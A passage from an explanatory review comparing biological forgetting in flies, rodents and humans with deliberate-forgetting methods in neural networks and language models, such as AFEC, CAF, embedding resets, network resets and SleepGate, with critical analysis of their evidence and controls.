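| Step size 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Equal average of 1,000 observations | 3.3 | 0.001 |

With drift, the best step size is about 0.095. The equal average, which never discounts an observation, does worse than using only the latest one, which has an error variance of 1. Without drift, forgetting only hurts in the long run, because the equal average keeps improving as observations accumulate, while the error with any fixed step size reaches a floor.

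The best rate depends on how fast the world changes. If the drift variance were 100 times smaller, the best step size would be about 0.01. Richards and Frankland describe a 2014 model of decision-making in flies, by Brea and colleagues, that led to the same conclusion. In the model, gradual forgetting earned the most reward when the link between actions and rewards changed over time, and faster changes required faster forgetting.

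A learner can also combine several rates of forgetting. In a 2007 study by Fusi and colleagues, monkeys learned to move left or right in response to images, and the correct responses sometimes reversed without warning. The model that best matched their behaviour had one process that quickly dropped the latest rule and a slower one that tracked long-term trends.

This argument supports reducing the influence of old information, not necessarily erasing it. If the old situation might return, a learner would do better to keep the memory and use it only in the right context. The hidden memories that researchers have recovered in mice and flies could serve this purpose.

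### When the lesson reverses

If forgetting helps animals adapt, blocking it should make them slower to learn when an old lesson is reversed. Shuai and colleagues tested this in 2010 by training flies to avoid one of two odours, then switching which odour came with shocks. Blocking Rac1, a protein that promotes forgetting, made flies worse at learning the reversal, while increasing its activity made them better at it.

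Blocking Rac1 may also interfere with the second lesson directly. Cervantes-Sandoval and colleagues found that in flies with defective Rac1, reversal training did not restore the approach-promoting neuron's response to the first odour. These flies might struggle with reversal because they can't undo the old change during retraining, even if forgetting between the lessons makes no difference.

A better test changes how much the learner forgets only between the two lessons. Epp, Silva Mera and colleagues (2016) did this in mice by altering the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus (*Neurogenesis-mediated forgetting minimizes proactive interference*). After the mice had learned where a platform was hidden in a pool, some had a running wheel for four weeks, which increased this growth and made them forget more. When the researchers moved the platform to the opposite side, the runners found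 it faster at first, but the other mice caught up with more training. Preventing the extra growth removed both the extra forgetting and the advantage. In another experiment, mice with reduced growth forgot less and were slower to find the new location.

Epp and colleagues also taught mice which of two scents marked food in each of two chambers. Runners later learned the reversed pairings faster but had no advantage in learning pairings of new scents and chambers, which makes a general improvement in learning less likely. However, the mice still had more or fewer new neurons than usual during the second lesson. In an earlier experiment, reducing the growth of new neurons before any training had impaired reversal but not initial learning, so these neurons may help with conflicting lessons other than by clearing old memories.

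The benefit did not appear in rats. Scott, Terstege and colleagues (*Adult neurogenesis mediates forgetting of multiple types of memory in the rat*, 2021) trained rats to match three images with positions on a touchscreen. Rats then given running wheels became less accurate, which suggests they had forgotten some of the pairings. But they did no better than inactive rats over ten days of training on new pairings of the same images and positions. Forgetting an old rule evidently does not always make a conflicting one easier to learn.

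What remains of a partly forgotten memory may also affect new learning. Li, Li and Zhou (2020), in *Memory Traces Diminished by Exercise Affect New Learning as Proactive Facilitation*, asked whether exercise makes mice forget a platform's exact location but leaves their search strategy intact. Their title describes the weakened memory as helping new learning.

### Losing the details

Richards and Frankland also argue that forgetting helps animals generalise. A network with many weights can fit accidental details of its training data and then do badly on new examples, a problem called overfitting. Regularisation methods prevent this by keeping the model simple. One of them, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Richards and Frankland compare this to the weakening of synapses. They also compare the loss of spines and the growth of new neurons to methods that remove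 weights or add noise to them.

Suppose the loss for one weight is $\frac{1}{2}k(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, where $\theta^*$ is the value that fits the data best and $k$ measures how strongly the data support it. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the weight settles at

$$\theta = \frac{k}{k+\lambda}\,\theta^*$$

For $\lambda = 1$, a strongly supported weight ($k = 10$) keeps 91% of its best value, while a weakly supported one ($k = 0.1$) keeps 9%. Weight decay is selective because training keeps pushing the strongly supported weight back toward its best value. Once training stops, decay shrinks both weights at the same rate, and general knowledge fades along with the details. An animal that has had a single frightening experience gets no further data, although its brain might replay the experience. The comparison with regularisation is therefore incomplete without a mechanism that renews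 the parts worth keeping.

Experiments link forgetting to a loss of detail. Soon after receiving shocks in one chamber, rodents freeze in that chamber but not in a different one. Weeks later, they freeze in both. In 2016 Migues and colleagues prevented this spread of fear in rats by blocking the removal of AMPA receptors from synapses, a treatment that also slows forgetting. In 2025 Ko and colleagues studied the role of new neurons. Preventing the growth of these neurons kept memories precise, and increasing it made memories generalise sooner, according to *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry*, a summary from the Italian neuroscience society (SINS).

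Another explanation for the loss of detail is that animals come to rely on a different memory. Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023), in *Engram neurons*, describe memories that depend on the hippocampus as detailed and those that depend on the prefrontal cortex as more general. However, Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation*, present evidence from mice that changes within a single brain region cause the loss.

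None of these results shows that the animals' predictions improved. In machine learning, better generalisation means fewer errors on new examples. A rat that freezes in a harmless chamber has generalised its fear, but it has also made an error. A fairer test would include both dangerous and safe new chambers and check whether forgetting helps the animal tell them apart.

### Forgetting without a change of task

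Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, set out to measure forgetting separately from performance. They let a learner generate answers from its own predictions and then train on them. Since these answers contain no new information, they should not change its predictions on average. Any average change counts as forgetting:

$$\Gamma_k = D(q \,\|\, q_k^*)$$

Here $q$ is the learner's original set of predictions, $q_k^*$ is the average prediction after $k$ such updates, and $D$ measures the difference between them.

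For example, a learner that has seen seven heads in ten coin flips might predict heads with a probability of 0.7. An imaginary head would raise this to 8/11, and an imaginary tail would lower it to 7/11. The average of the two, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each flip is, is still 0.7, so the learner has forgotten nothing. Sanati and colleagues prove that learners that follow Bayes' rule exactly never forget in this sense, even if their assumptions about the world are wrong. These learners still change as they learn, so change alone is not evidence of forgetting.

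A running average with a step size of 0.1 would also pass this coin test. Its prediction would move to 0.73 or 0.63, again with an expected value of 0.7, even though old flips keep losing influence. The measure can therefore fail to detect forgetting that helps a learner keep up with change.

Sanati and colleagues estimated $\Gamma_k$ by training many copies of a network on its own answers, usually for 40 updates. Their tests included fitting a curve to 40 points, classifying images and learning to balance a pole. Forgetting occurred in every setting, even when the data did not change, and it rose sharply at a task boundary. They also varied the training methods and networks:

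| Change | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| More momentum, which carries part of each step into the next | Increased | Fastest at an intermediate setting, 0.9 |
| Larger batches of training examples | Decreased, then levelled off | Faster |
| Less noise in the data | Increased | Faster |
| Larger store of past experience, pole balancing | Lowest at an intermediate size | Best at an intermediate size |
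| More complex image networks | Increased | More accurate |

In the curve-fitting tests that varied momentum and network size, networks that forgot a moderate amount learned most efficiently. Sanati and colleagues conclude that networks use forgetting to adapt efficiently, but they never changed forgetting directly. Momentum can speed up training by building up speed in a consistent direction, and forgetting might be a side effect. Larger batches both reduced forgetting and sped up learning, which is hard to explain if forgetting itself helps. Efficiency here means how quickly the training loss falls, so it doesn't measure how well a network keeps old skills or handles new examples.

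To test whether forgetting affects how fast a network learns, researchers would need to vary forgetting while holding the data, network and training settings fixed. They could add a penalty that makes the network's predictions more or less stable when it trains on its own answers. If learning were fastest at a moderate level of forgetting, the case that forgetting speeds up learning would be much stronger.

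### From a benefit to a mechanism

Even if forgetting clearly helps, that does not show which biological mechanism, if any, is worth copying. Shrinking the weights by 1% for each new pattern prevents a Hopfield network from collapsing, and a fixed step size is enough to track a drifting quantity. Neither method needs an artificial version of Rac1 or of new neurons. An algorithm modelled on one of these mechanisms should therefore have to outperform simple decay when both are tuned equally carefully. It might do so by choosing better what to forget, but comparing it only with a network that never forgets would not reveal this advantage.

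## Artificial networks that forget on purpose

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps a network's important weights near their old values. This hurts learning when what the network learned on an earlier task interferes with the next one. Several methods therefore make a network discard or weaken part of what it has stored. Most are named after forgetting or sleep in animals, but they act on very different things, from the weights to the text in a language model's context. For the methods that act on weights, the obvious control is weight decay.

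### A looser hold on earlier tasks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AFEC*, added a forgetting factor to EWC. AFEC (Active Forgetting with synaptic Expansion-Convergence) mixes the bell curve that EWC uses for each weight with a broader one that describes the weight before any learning:

$$p_\beta(\theta) \propto p(\theta \mid \text{old data})^{1-\beta}\;p(\theta)^{\beta}$$

The forgetting factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the network keeps everything, and AFEC is the same as EWC. At 1 the network starts the new task as if it had learned nothing. In between, the curves widen and the old values constrain the weights less. The factor is the same for every weight, so it does not target the knowledge that conflicts with the new task.

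The forgetting happens when a new task arrives:

1. A temporary set of weights learns the new task alone, with no penalty for departing from the old values.
2. The algorithm calculates how important each temporary weight is to the new task.
3. The main network learns the new task under two penalties, one pulling its weights towards their old values and the other towards the temporary ones.
4. The algorithm discards the temporary weights.

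The main network therefore minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i^{\text{old}}(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2 + \frac{\lambda_e}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i^{\text{new}}(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{new}})^2$$

where each $\Omega_i$ is an importance and $\lambda_e$ grows in proportion to $\beta/(1-\beta)$.

Suppose a weight equals 1 after the old task, with an importance of 10, and the new task's loss is $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, EWC leaves the weight at 0.91. AFEC adds a pull towards the new task's solution, which moves the weight to 0.83 with $\lambda_e = 1$. EWC alone would also reach 0.83 with $\lambda = 0.5$, so for a loss this simple, AFEC is equivalent to EWC with a weaker penalty. Deep networks have more complicated losses, and the temporary weights may reach a solution that the main network would not. Wang and colleagues also tuned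 $\lambda$ for ordinary EWC, so a weaker penalty alone probably does not explain their results.

They added the same forgetting term to synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses (MAS). The table gives average accuracy at the end of each sequence, first without forgetting and then with it. The networks were given the task identity of each image.

| Sequence of tasks | EWC | MAS | Synaptic intelligence |
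|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar classes grouped | 51.74% → 55.24% | 52.18% → 54.89% | 51.97% → 53.90% |
| CIFAR-100, classes grouped at random | 69.18% → 72.29% | 69.41% → 71.20% | 69.21% → 70.13% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 77.75% → 81.25% | 77.39% → 80.01% | 76.69% → 78.49% |
| ImageNet-100 | 73.82% → 75.46% | 74.72% → 75.66% | 72.97% → 74.14% |

The gain came from learning new tasks better. Despite its name, AFEC lost about as much accuracy on old tasks as EWC did.

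Of the three CIFAR sequences, earlier learning was least helpful in the first and most helpful in the third, but adding forgetting to EWC raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in both. If AFEC works by removing harmful knowledge, it should help most where earlier tasks interfere most, so the gain should have been larger in the first sequence.

Interference was much clearer in Atari games. Networks that had already learned other games earned 31–54% less reward on a new game than freshly initialised ones. Adding forgetting to EWC raised the best reward on new games by 28–51%, depending on the sequence of games.

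Another test shows that protecting old weights can even damage knowledge worth reusing. Wang and colleagues trained networks to place ten kinds of image around a circle, then trained them on a conflicting arrangement. Next, they froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on a rotated version of the first arrangement. In all four kinds of network they tried, EWC did worse than training with no protection, and AFEC did better than both.

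Wang and colleagues base AFEC's biological claim on their own experiments with flies, which they summarise only briefly. After flies learned to avoid an odour, the mushroom body gained active zones, the sites where neurons release transmitter. The extra sites disappeared over the following hours, at about the same pace as the memory. Blocking the protein Rac1 prevented both the increase and the forgetting.

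AFEC resembles this process only loosely. The flies learned a single task and forgot it within hours, whereas AFEC weakens old knowledge only when there is a new task to learn. Its temporary weights are also a separate set trained only on the new task, not extra connections that grow on a working circuit and then disappear.

### Weight decay and five learners

Two years later the group showed that the temporary weights were unnecessary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating neuro-inspired adaptability for continual learning in artificial intelligence*, derived a second version from the same mixture of curves. It weakens EWC's penalty by a factor of $1-\beta$ and adds a uniform pull towards zero:

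$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i^{\text{old}}(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2 + \frac{\lambda_{\text{f}}}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The last term is weight decay. If researchers keep EWC's original $\lambda$ and tune only $\lambda_{\text{f}}$, the method is EWC with weight decay, as the group acknowledges. Tuning both strengths together raised accuracy only slightly. The simple control gives most of the benefit with less than half the computation of the original AFEC.

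This forgetting did not improve joint training, so it does more here than prevent overfitting. It may keep the network plastic. Dohare and colleagues had already found that a penalty on large weights helps networks keep learning through thousands of tasks. MESU, which gradually discards old evidence, also pulls each weight back towards its starting value.

The 2023 method, called CAF, also copies a feature of the fly's anatomy. One part of the mushroom body has five compartments that process experiences in parallel and forget at different rates. CAF replaces one network with five narrower ones and feeds a weighted sum of their signals into a shared output. On the CIFAR tasks, the five networks have 0.88 million weights in total, compared with 0.84 million for the single network, so extra size does not explain the gain. Each of the five has its own forgetting strength, which training adjusts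 while holding the average fixed. Another penalty controls how much their predictions differ.

The ablations separate the effects of these parts fairly well. Forgetting helps even a single network, so its benefit does not depend on having several learners. With five learners, it also helps by adjusting how much they differ, with different forgetting rates pushing them apart if they start out too similar and forgetting bringing them closer together if they start out too different. The penalty on their predictions, which involves no forgetting, also produced a large improvement by itself. CAF outperformed both a single network and the average of five independently trained ones of similar total size, so letting the learners work together also helps.

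The idea of using parallel learners with different forgetting rates may have come from the fly, but copying its five compartments brought no consistent advantage. With total size held about equal, networks with four learners did best on Omniglot's handwritten characters, those with six on the CIFAR-100 tasks with similar classes grouped, and those with seven on two sets of larger images. The differences were usually small.

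### Resetting a language model's embeddings

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of learned numbers, and the rest of the model, called the body, processes those lists. To adapt an English model to another language, researchers can keep the body fixed and train new embeddings on text in that language. They separately train the body to do a task in English, then combine it with the new embeddings. This works poorly with fewer than about ten million tokens in the new language, which is a problem for languages with little written material online.

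Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, prepared a model to learn other languages by repeatedly resetting its embeddings during its original English training. Every 1,000 updates, they replaced all the embeddings with random values but kept the rest of the model's weights. Training lasted 125,000 updates, so the rest of the model had to adapt to new embeddings more than 100 times. The loss jumped after each reset and then fell again. The resets stopped before the model began learning another language.

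They then adapted RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, using only five million tokens of each new language:

| Test | Standard training | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), 14 languages | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Question answering (MLQA), 6 languages | 34.3 | 43.4 |
| Question answering (XQuAD), 10 languages | 36.1 | 49.0 |
| XNLI in English | 86.1 | 85.1 |

Chen and colleagues also report larger figures that average each language's relative improvement, such as a 60.9% gain on XQuAD, which is 12.9 points. Languages distant from English benefited most. On XNLI, Thai rose from 35.3, close to chance, to 59.7, while Vietnamese fell from 65.8 to 62.8. The model trained with resets also adapted faster, averaging 57.8 on XNLI after 5,000 steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard model.

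Forgetting helps here, unusually, by improving the body's ability to work with unfamiliar embeddings. The erased English embeddings were not outdated or harmful, and the model had to relearn them after every reset. Chen and colleagues suggest that the body of a standard model relies on shortcuts tied to one set of embeddings, and they compare the resets to meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

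Weight decay would be a poor substitute because shrinking every embedding by the same fraction leaves their directions unchanged, so the body could keep relying on the same shortcuts. A more informative control would add enough random noise to disrupt the embeddings without erasing them. If this worked as well as erasing them, the benefit would come from varying the embeddings rather than forgetting them.

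### Resetting an agent but keeping its data

In reinforcement learning, an agent collects its own training data by acting, so an early mistake can affect everything it learns later. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot. After the agent had collected 100 experiences, they trained it on them 100,000 times before returning to normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

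They then tested whether the data or the network was the problem. An agent trained nine times for every step it took performed badly, but a fresh network given that agent's stored experience learned quickly. So the data were good enough, but the old network had become unable to learn from them.

Their remedy was to reinitialise part or all of the network at regular intervals, meaning to replace its learned weights with fresh starting values. The agent kept its replay buffer, the store of past experience on which it trains. They tried this with three learning algorithms:

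| Algorithm and task | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last layer, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated movement | Whole network, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, movement from images | Last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

These scores average the middle half of the results. The evidence is weakest for SAC, because the confidence intervals with and without resets overlap.

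Performance dropped after each reset but often recovered within a few thousand steps. On tasks where early experience had limited the agent's learning, it then did better than before. Resets brought no major benefit on a running task that the agent already handled well.

A reset erases what the network has learned, but the network can recover because the replay buffer still holds its past experience. When Nikishin and colleagues periodically emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly. If past data are unavailable, as in the tests of EWC without stored images, resetting the whole network would erase all the old tasks, and the network could not relearn them.

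Nikishin and colleagues report that neither L2 regularisation nor dropout (switching off random units during training) overcame the problem the way resets did. This is better evidence for deliberate erasure than AFEC provides. The inspiration comes from the psychological idea of "primacy bias", people's tendency to rely too heavily on first experiences, rather than from any process by which brains forget. Other methods reset only inactive units, an approach with its own biological comparison.

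### Ignoring outdated text

A language model can also have trouble with old information in its input. Suppose a document gives a price as £20, then £25, then £30, and someone asks for the current price. Xie cites a 2025 study by Wang and Sun in which models gave outdated values more often as the number of updates grew, even when the latest value came just before the question. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier learning disrupts the recall of something newer.

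A transformer, the design behind most language models, stores a "key" and a "value" for each token it has processed. To produce the next token, it compares a query with every key and gives more weight to the values whose keys match best. If a text states an old price and later a new one, the two have similar keys, so the old price can take weight away from the new one.

Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposed a method called SleepGate that reduces the influence of outdated entries:

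1. A tagger marks an entry as outdated if a later one appears to concern the same thing.
2. A small network, the forgetting gate, gives each entry a retention score $r$ between 0 and 1.
3. The model reads the stored entries again, with each entry's influence multiplied by $r^5$ before the influences are rescaled to add up to 1.

An entry with a score of 0.5 keeps about 3% of its relative influence, and one with a score of 0.01 keeps almost none. Xie calls this second reading "sleep". In the full design, sleep happens when the model's attention is spread too evenly, when many entries are outdated, or after a set number of tokens. That design can also merge or delete entries, but the version Xie tested only reduces their influence. The model's weights do not change, so it keeps everything it learned in training.

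The test used a small model, with 793,000 weights before the SleepGate parts were added, and artificial sequences that gave one item up to 30 successive values. The model then had to produce the latest value:

| Number of values | SleepGate correct | SleepGate gave an outdated value | Standard model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
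| 10 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 62.0% | 2.5% |

The first row undermines the comparison because the standard model was right just 8% of the time even with only one value and nothing outdated to ignore. It had evidently not learned to look up values at all, so its failures in later rows are weak evidence about interference. None of the other four alternatives exceeded 18% at any depth. Some of SleepGate's advantage may come from its training, which included an extra loss for retrieving the current value and labels showing which entries were outdated. A fair control would give the standard model the same retrieval training without the gate.

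SleepGate's own decline is more informative, because its errors shifted towards outdated values as updates accumulated. Xie suggests that many suppressed entries together kept enough influence to outweigh the correct one. But at a score of 0.01, even 29 outdated entries would together have only about three billionths of the influence of one fully retained entry that matched equally well. The gate more likely gave many outdated entries much higher scores, which fits Xie's other suggestion, that the tagger could not tell so many similar entries apart.

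### Deleting an agent's records

Many AI agents, language models that carry out tasks for a user, keep records of past conversations in an external database and search it when they need them. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, proposed a rule for deleting the least useful records when the database fills up. Each record receives a score:

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{quality} + 0.3 \times \text{business value} + 0.2 \times \text{recency and use} + 0.1 \times \text{safety}$$

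Quality and business value each have a maximum of 3. The safety term is −10 for dangerous material, −2 for sensitive personal information and 0 otherwise. When the database exceeds 70% of its full size, the system deletes the lowest-scoring tenth of its records.

Gu and colleagues tested this on two sets of more than 430,000 records each from a customer service assistant at China Mobile, one from Guangdong province and one from all 31 provinces. They added 1,000 dangerous examples from a public dataset to each. Storage fell by 30%, as the 70% limit guaranteed, and searches of the Guangdong records took 23% less time. The more interesting result is which records survived:

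| Type of record | Kept, Guangdong | Kept, 31 provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| General (generic or low quality) | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| Sensitive | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| Dangerous | 0% | 0% |

Deleting 30% of the records at random would also have kept about 70% of the important ones. The system kept almost all the generic records, which is the opposite of what the scoring rule should do. Either the scores did not match the categories or the system did not apply the rule as described. Gu and colleagues call the loss of important records a trade-off, but a better rule would have deleted generic records first.

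The safety term is also weaker than it looks, because the formula multiplies it by 0.1. A dangerous record with top marks for quality and business value would score at least $1.2 + 0.9 - 1 = 1.1$. A harmless but generic record with marks of 1 for both could score as little as 0.7, and would be deleted first. All the dangerous records in the test were deleted, but the formula does not guarantee that. A separate rule that always deletes dangerous material would be safer.

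Each record is a separate item, so deleting one leaves the others intact, and restoring a backup brings it back exactly. Changing a weight, however, can damage several skills, because a weight usually contributes to many at once. Deleting a record also leaves the model's weights untouched, so the model retains anything it learned from the same information in training. Gu and colleagues therefore do the opposite of Nikishin and colleagues, who erased what a network had learned but kept the data it had learned from.

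### Forgetting specified information

Unlike all these methods, machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data, such as one person's records, from a trained model. It succeeds if the resulting model matches one trained without those data, and the model is not required or expected to learn better afterwards.

Suppose a model is just the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. Unlearning the 9 means subtracting it from the total of 15 and dividing by 2, which gives 3, the same result as if the 9 had never been included. Shrinking the average by 10%, as weight decay might, gives 4.5, which weakens the influence of all three numbers without removing any of them.

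A deep network has no such total to subtract from, because each example changes the weights from which every later update starts. Retraining without the unwanted data is the surest method, but it can take a great deal of computation. Researchers who propose a faster method have to show that it comes close to the same result.

Forgetting can help a learner and still completely fail this test of unlearning. Nikishin and colleagues' agents relearn from the same stored experience after every reset, which is why the resets work. SleepGate leaves outdated entries in place and only reduces their influence. Unlearning would fail if even a hidden trace remained that the right cue could revive, like the silent memories found in flies and mice.

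### Biological mechanism or borrowed name?

CAF has the clearest link to biology, because the mushroom body has parallel compartments that forget at different rates, and the ablations suggest that differences between learners matter. AFEC starts from a specific finding about flies but keeps little of it, and weight decay gives much the same benefit. The embedding resets of Chen and colleagues share only the term "active forgetting" with the biology. No known forgetting process in animals replaces every connection in one part of the brain with random values on a fixed schedule.

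Gu and colleagues cite the hippocampus, synaptic pruning and Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century forgetting curve. Their algorithm is a ranked list with a size limit. The right controls are deleting the oldest records or deleting records at random. For important records, the reported results are no better than random deletion would give.

SleepGate resembles Ryan and Frankland's account of forgetting more closely than Tononi and Cirelli's theory of sleep. Ryan and Frankland propose that a mismatch between expectation and experience makes a memory harder to reach without destroying it. Similarly, SleepGate suppresses an entry because newer information conflicts with it, but keeps the entry in storage. In Tononi and Cirelli's theory, sleep weakens synapses across the brain, whether or not anything has contradicted the memories they hold. AFEC and the scheduled resets also weaken or erase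 whatever is in the affected weights, regardless of whether it conflicts with anything new.

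## What inactivity does to neurons and synapses in the brain

The phrase "use it or lose it" covers three different losses. A synapse can disappear while both of its neurons survive, a neuron can die, or an animal can lose a skill. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Inactivity can also make the remaining synapses stronger.

### Competition between the eyes

The most famous evidence for the phrase comes from Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel, who covered kittens' eyes in the 1960s and later recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* summarises three of their experiments:

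| What the kittens experienced | Response of neurons in the visual cortex |
|---|---|
| One eye closed for at least a month | Over 98% did not respond to that eye |
| Both eyes closed from birth | More than half still responded to both eyes |
| Eyes covered in turn, never open together | Nearly all responded to only one eye |

A closed eye lost most of its connections only when the other eye stayed open. Closing both eyes did less damage than closing one, so inactivity alone can't explain the loss. In the third experiment, both eyes saw regularly, but most neurons still lost one of their two inputs. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the eyes compete for connections.

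This competition changes the wiring itself. The nerve endings that carry the closed eye's signals shrink while those of the open eye spread (*Visual Cortex Plasticity*). In studies collected by *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, the closed eye kept only 22–25% of the cortical territory, and two and a half days of closure greatly reduced the number of neurons that responded to both eyes.

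The kittens lost connections, and *Against cortical reorganisation* reports that they were also clumsy and saw very poorly through the reopened eye. Children can develop a similar problem, called amblyopia, if a cataract or a misaligned eye unbalances the signals reaching the cortex.

Adult animals are much less vulnerable. According to *Brief localised monocular deprivation in adults alters binocular rivalry predominance retinotopically*, closing one eye of an adult cat for a year did not shift the balance between the eyes. *Against cortical reorganisation* describes the effect in adults as far weaker, but not absent.

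Researchers disagree about what happens to adult cortex that loses its input. Statsenko, Kuznetsov and Ljubisaljevich (2025), in *Hallmarks of Brain Plasticity*, write that after an amputation, neighbouring regions expand into the deprived area, starting within minutes as hidden connections come into use. *Against cortical reorganisation* disputes the idea that deprived areas take on a new function. Changes this fast probably involve connections that already existed, so they are weak evidence that disuse removed the ones used before the amputation.

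### Pruning and cell death in the young brain

Competition also removes connections elsewhere in the developing nervous system. Several nerve fibres at first connect to the same muscle fibre, and then all but one withdraw. In *Competition from newborn granule cells does not drive axonal retraction*, Lopez, Pelkey and colleagues (2012) tested whether mature neurons in the hippocampus still compete in this way.

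They built on an experiment by Yasuda and colleagues in mice two to four weeks old. The group used tetanus toxin to stop some of the hippocampus's granule cells from releasing transmitter, while newborn granule cells nearby kept transmitting. Competition from the newborn cells made the silenced cells withdraw their axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The silenced cells later began to die.

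Lopez and colleagues silenced mature granule cells in adult mice in the same way for three to six months. The axons stayed in place and kept their synapses, and the cells' electrical properties did not change significantly. In related work, transmission recovered fully once the researchers switched the toxin off. The toxin blocks only a neuron's output, so these cells could still receive signals and fire. The experiment therefore shows that a mature neuron can survive for months without affecting its targets, but it doesn't show whether the neuron could survive without any activity.

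The link between activity and survival is clearer for young interneurons, most of which inhibit nearby neurons. In mice, up to 40% of cortical interneurons die between the fifth and tenth days after birth. *Activity-dependent regulation of cortical cell numbers* (Wong, 2025) reviews experiments showing that less active interneurons are more likely to die. Raising their excitability increased survival and lowering it reduced survival, so activity itself helps keep them alive. Outside this short period, changing activity has little effect on cell numbers.

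The effect of activity on survival also depends on the source of the activity and the type of neuron. Blocking the signals carried by glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, increased cell death in most types of interneuron but not in bipolar cells, whose survival appears to depend on serotonin. In the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, *Input-specific control of interneuron numbers in nascent striatal networks* found that extra input from the cortex raised the number of one type of interneuron by about 20% and left another unchanged. *Gabaergic Interneurons in Early Brain Development* reports that activity promotes the death of one short-lived cell type, the Cajal-Retzius neuron.

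Inactivity may also slow pruning by reducing the number of microglia, which engulf synapses. Wong describes a 2025 study by Kumaraguru and colleagues in which young mice had fewer microglia after their whiskers were plucked, which reduces activity in the cortex. When the signals neurons use to regulate microglia were disrupted, the microglia engulfed fewer synaptic terminals and the mice did worse at recognising objects and other mice.

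### New neurons in the adult hippocampus

Adult rodents keep producing granule cells, but about half of the new cells die between one and four weeks of age, according to *Neuroligin-1 knockdown reduces survival of adult-generated newborn hippocampal neurons*. In 2006 Tashiro and colleagues used a virus to delete part of the NMDA receptor from newborn cells in mice. The Salk Institute's *Life and death in the hippocampus* (2006) reports that fewer of these cells survived than newborn cells in mice given a harmless virus. Fred Gage, who led the laboratory, said that young neurons compete with mature cells and with one another in this process.

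New neurons seem to need the NMDA receptor even when their rivals lack it too, so competition may not fully explain why new cells without it are less likely to survive. In *Role of NMDA Receptors in Adult Neurogenesis and Normal Development*, Åmellem, Yovianto and colleagues (2021) deleted the receptor from granule cells generally, which should have removed any competitive disadvantage. Fewer new cells still survived in the upper (dorsal) part of the region. But the deletion also disturbed the region's development, which could have harmed the new cells indirectly.

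Other evidence suggests that competition affects whether new neurons survive. *Enhanced plasticity of mature granule cells reduces survival of newborn neurons* found that fewer newborn neurons survived when mature ones were more plastic. Stimulation can also save new neurons. *LTP induction within a narrow critical period of immature stages* found that inducing LTP in adult rats increased the survival of new neurons at a particular immature stage.

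Experience has a similar effect in the olfactory bulb, which processes smells. *Is integration and survival of newborn neurons the bottleneck* reports that blocking smell as new neurons were joining the circuit killed more of them, and that learning to distinguish odours saved more. It also reports that exercise, stress and other influences mostly change how many neurons the brain produces rather than how many survive. A higher count of new neurons therefore doesn't prove that use kept them alive.

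### How many new neurons do adult humans have?

Nuclear weapons tests raised atmospheric carbon-14, and cells incorporate carbon into their DNA when they divide. In 2013 Spalding and colleagues used this to estimate the age of neurons from people who had died between the ages of 19 and 92. According to *Humanised Environmental Enrichment*, they found that about 35% of hippocampal neurons belonged to a group that renews itself, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 63%. About 1.75% of this group turned over each year, or roughly 700 new neurons a day. The remaining neurons died slowly without replacement.

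Five years later, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, looked for young neurons directly by staining brain tissue and found them in children but not in adults, as *Birth of New Neurons in the Human Hippocampus Ends in Childhood* reports.

Staining for doublecortin, the standard protein marker of new neurons, can miss these neurons or mistake other cells for them. *The Neurogenic Niche* explains that if tissue is kept in fixative for weeks or months, the antibodies that detect doublecortin may no longer reach it. Cells other than young neurons also contain the protein.

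Newer studies identify cells by the activity of many genes. In 2025, Dumitru and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on cells from young children and used it to find dividing precursors of neurons in adults. The Transmitter's *Machine learning spots neural progenitors in adult human brains* reports that 5 of the 14 adults had no detectable precursors. Sceptics argue that such rare cells may have little effect on the brain. *Human hippocampal neurogenesis in adulthood, ageing and Alzheimer's disease* (2026) analysed 355,997 cell nuclei and identified stem cells and immature neurons in adult brains. According to Northwestern Medicine, people with exceptional memory in old age had at least twice as many new neurons as their healthy peers.

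*Harnessing the stem cell potential in the human hippocampus* (Mhatre and Moore, 2026) treats the existence of adult human neurogenesis as settled. The evidence increasingly supports this, but the number of new neurons remains uncertain and seems to vary widely between people. None of these studies shows that using new neurons keeps them alive in humans. A good memory might help new neurons survive, new neurons might improve memory, or good health might cause both.

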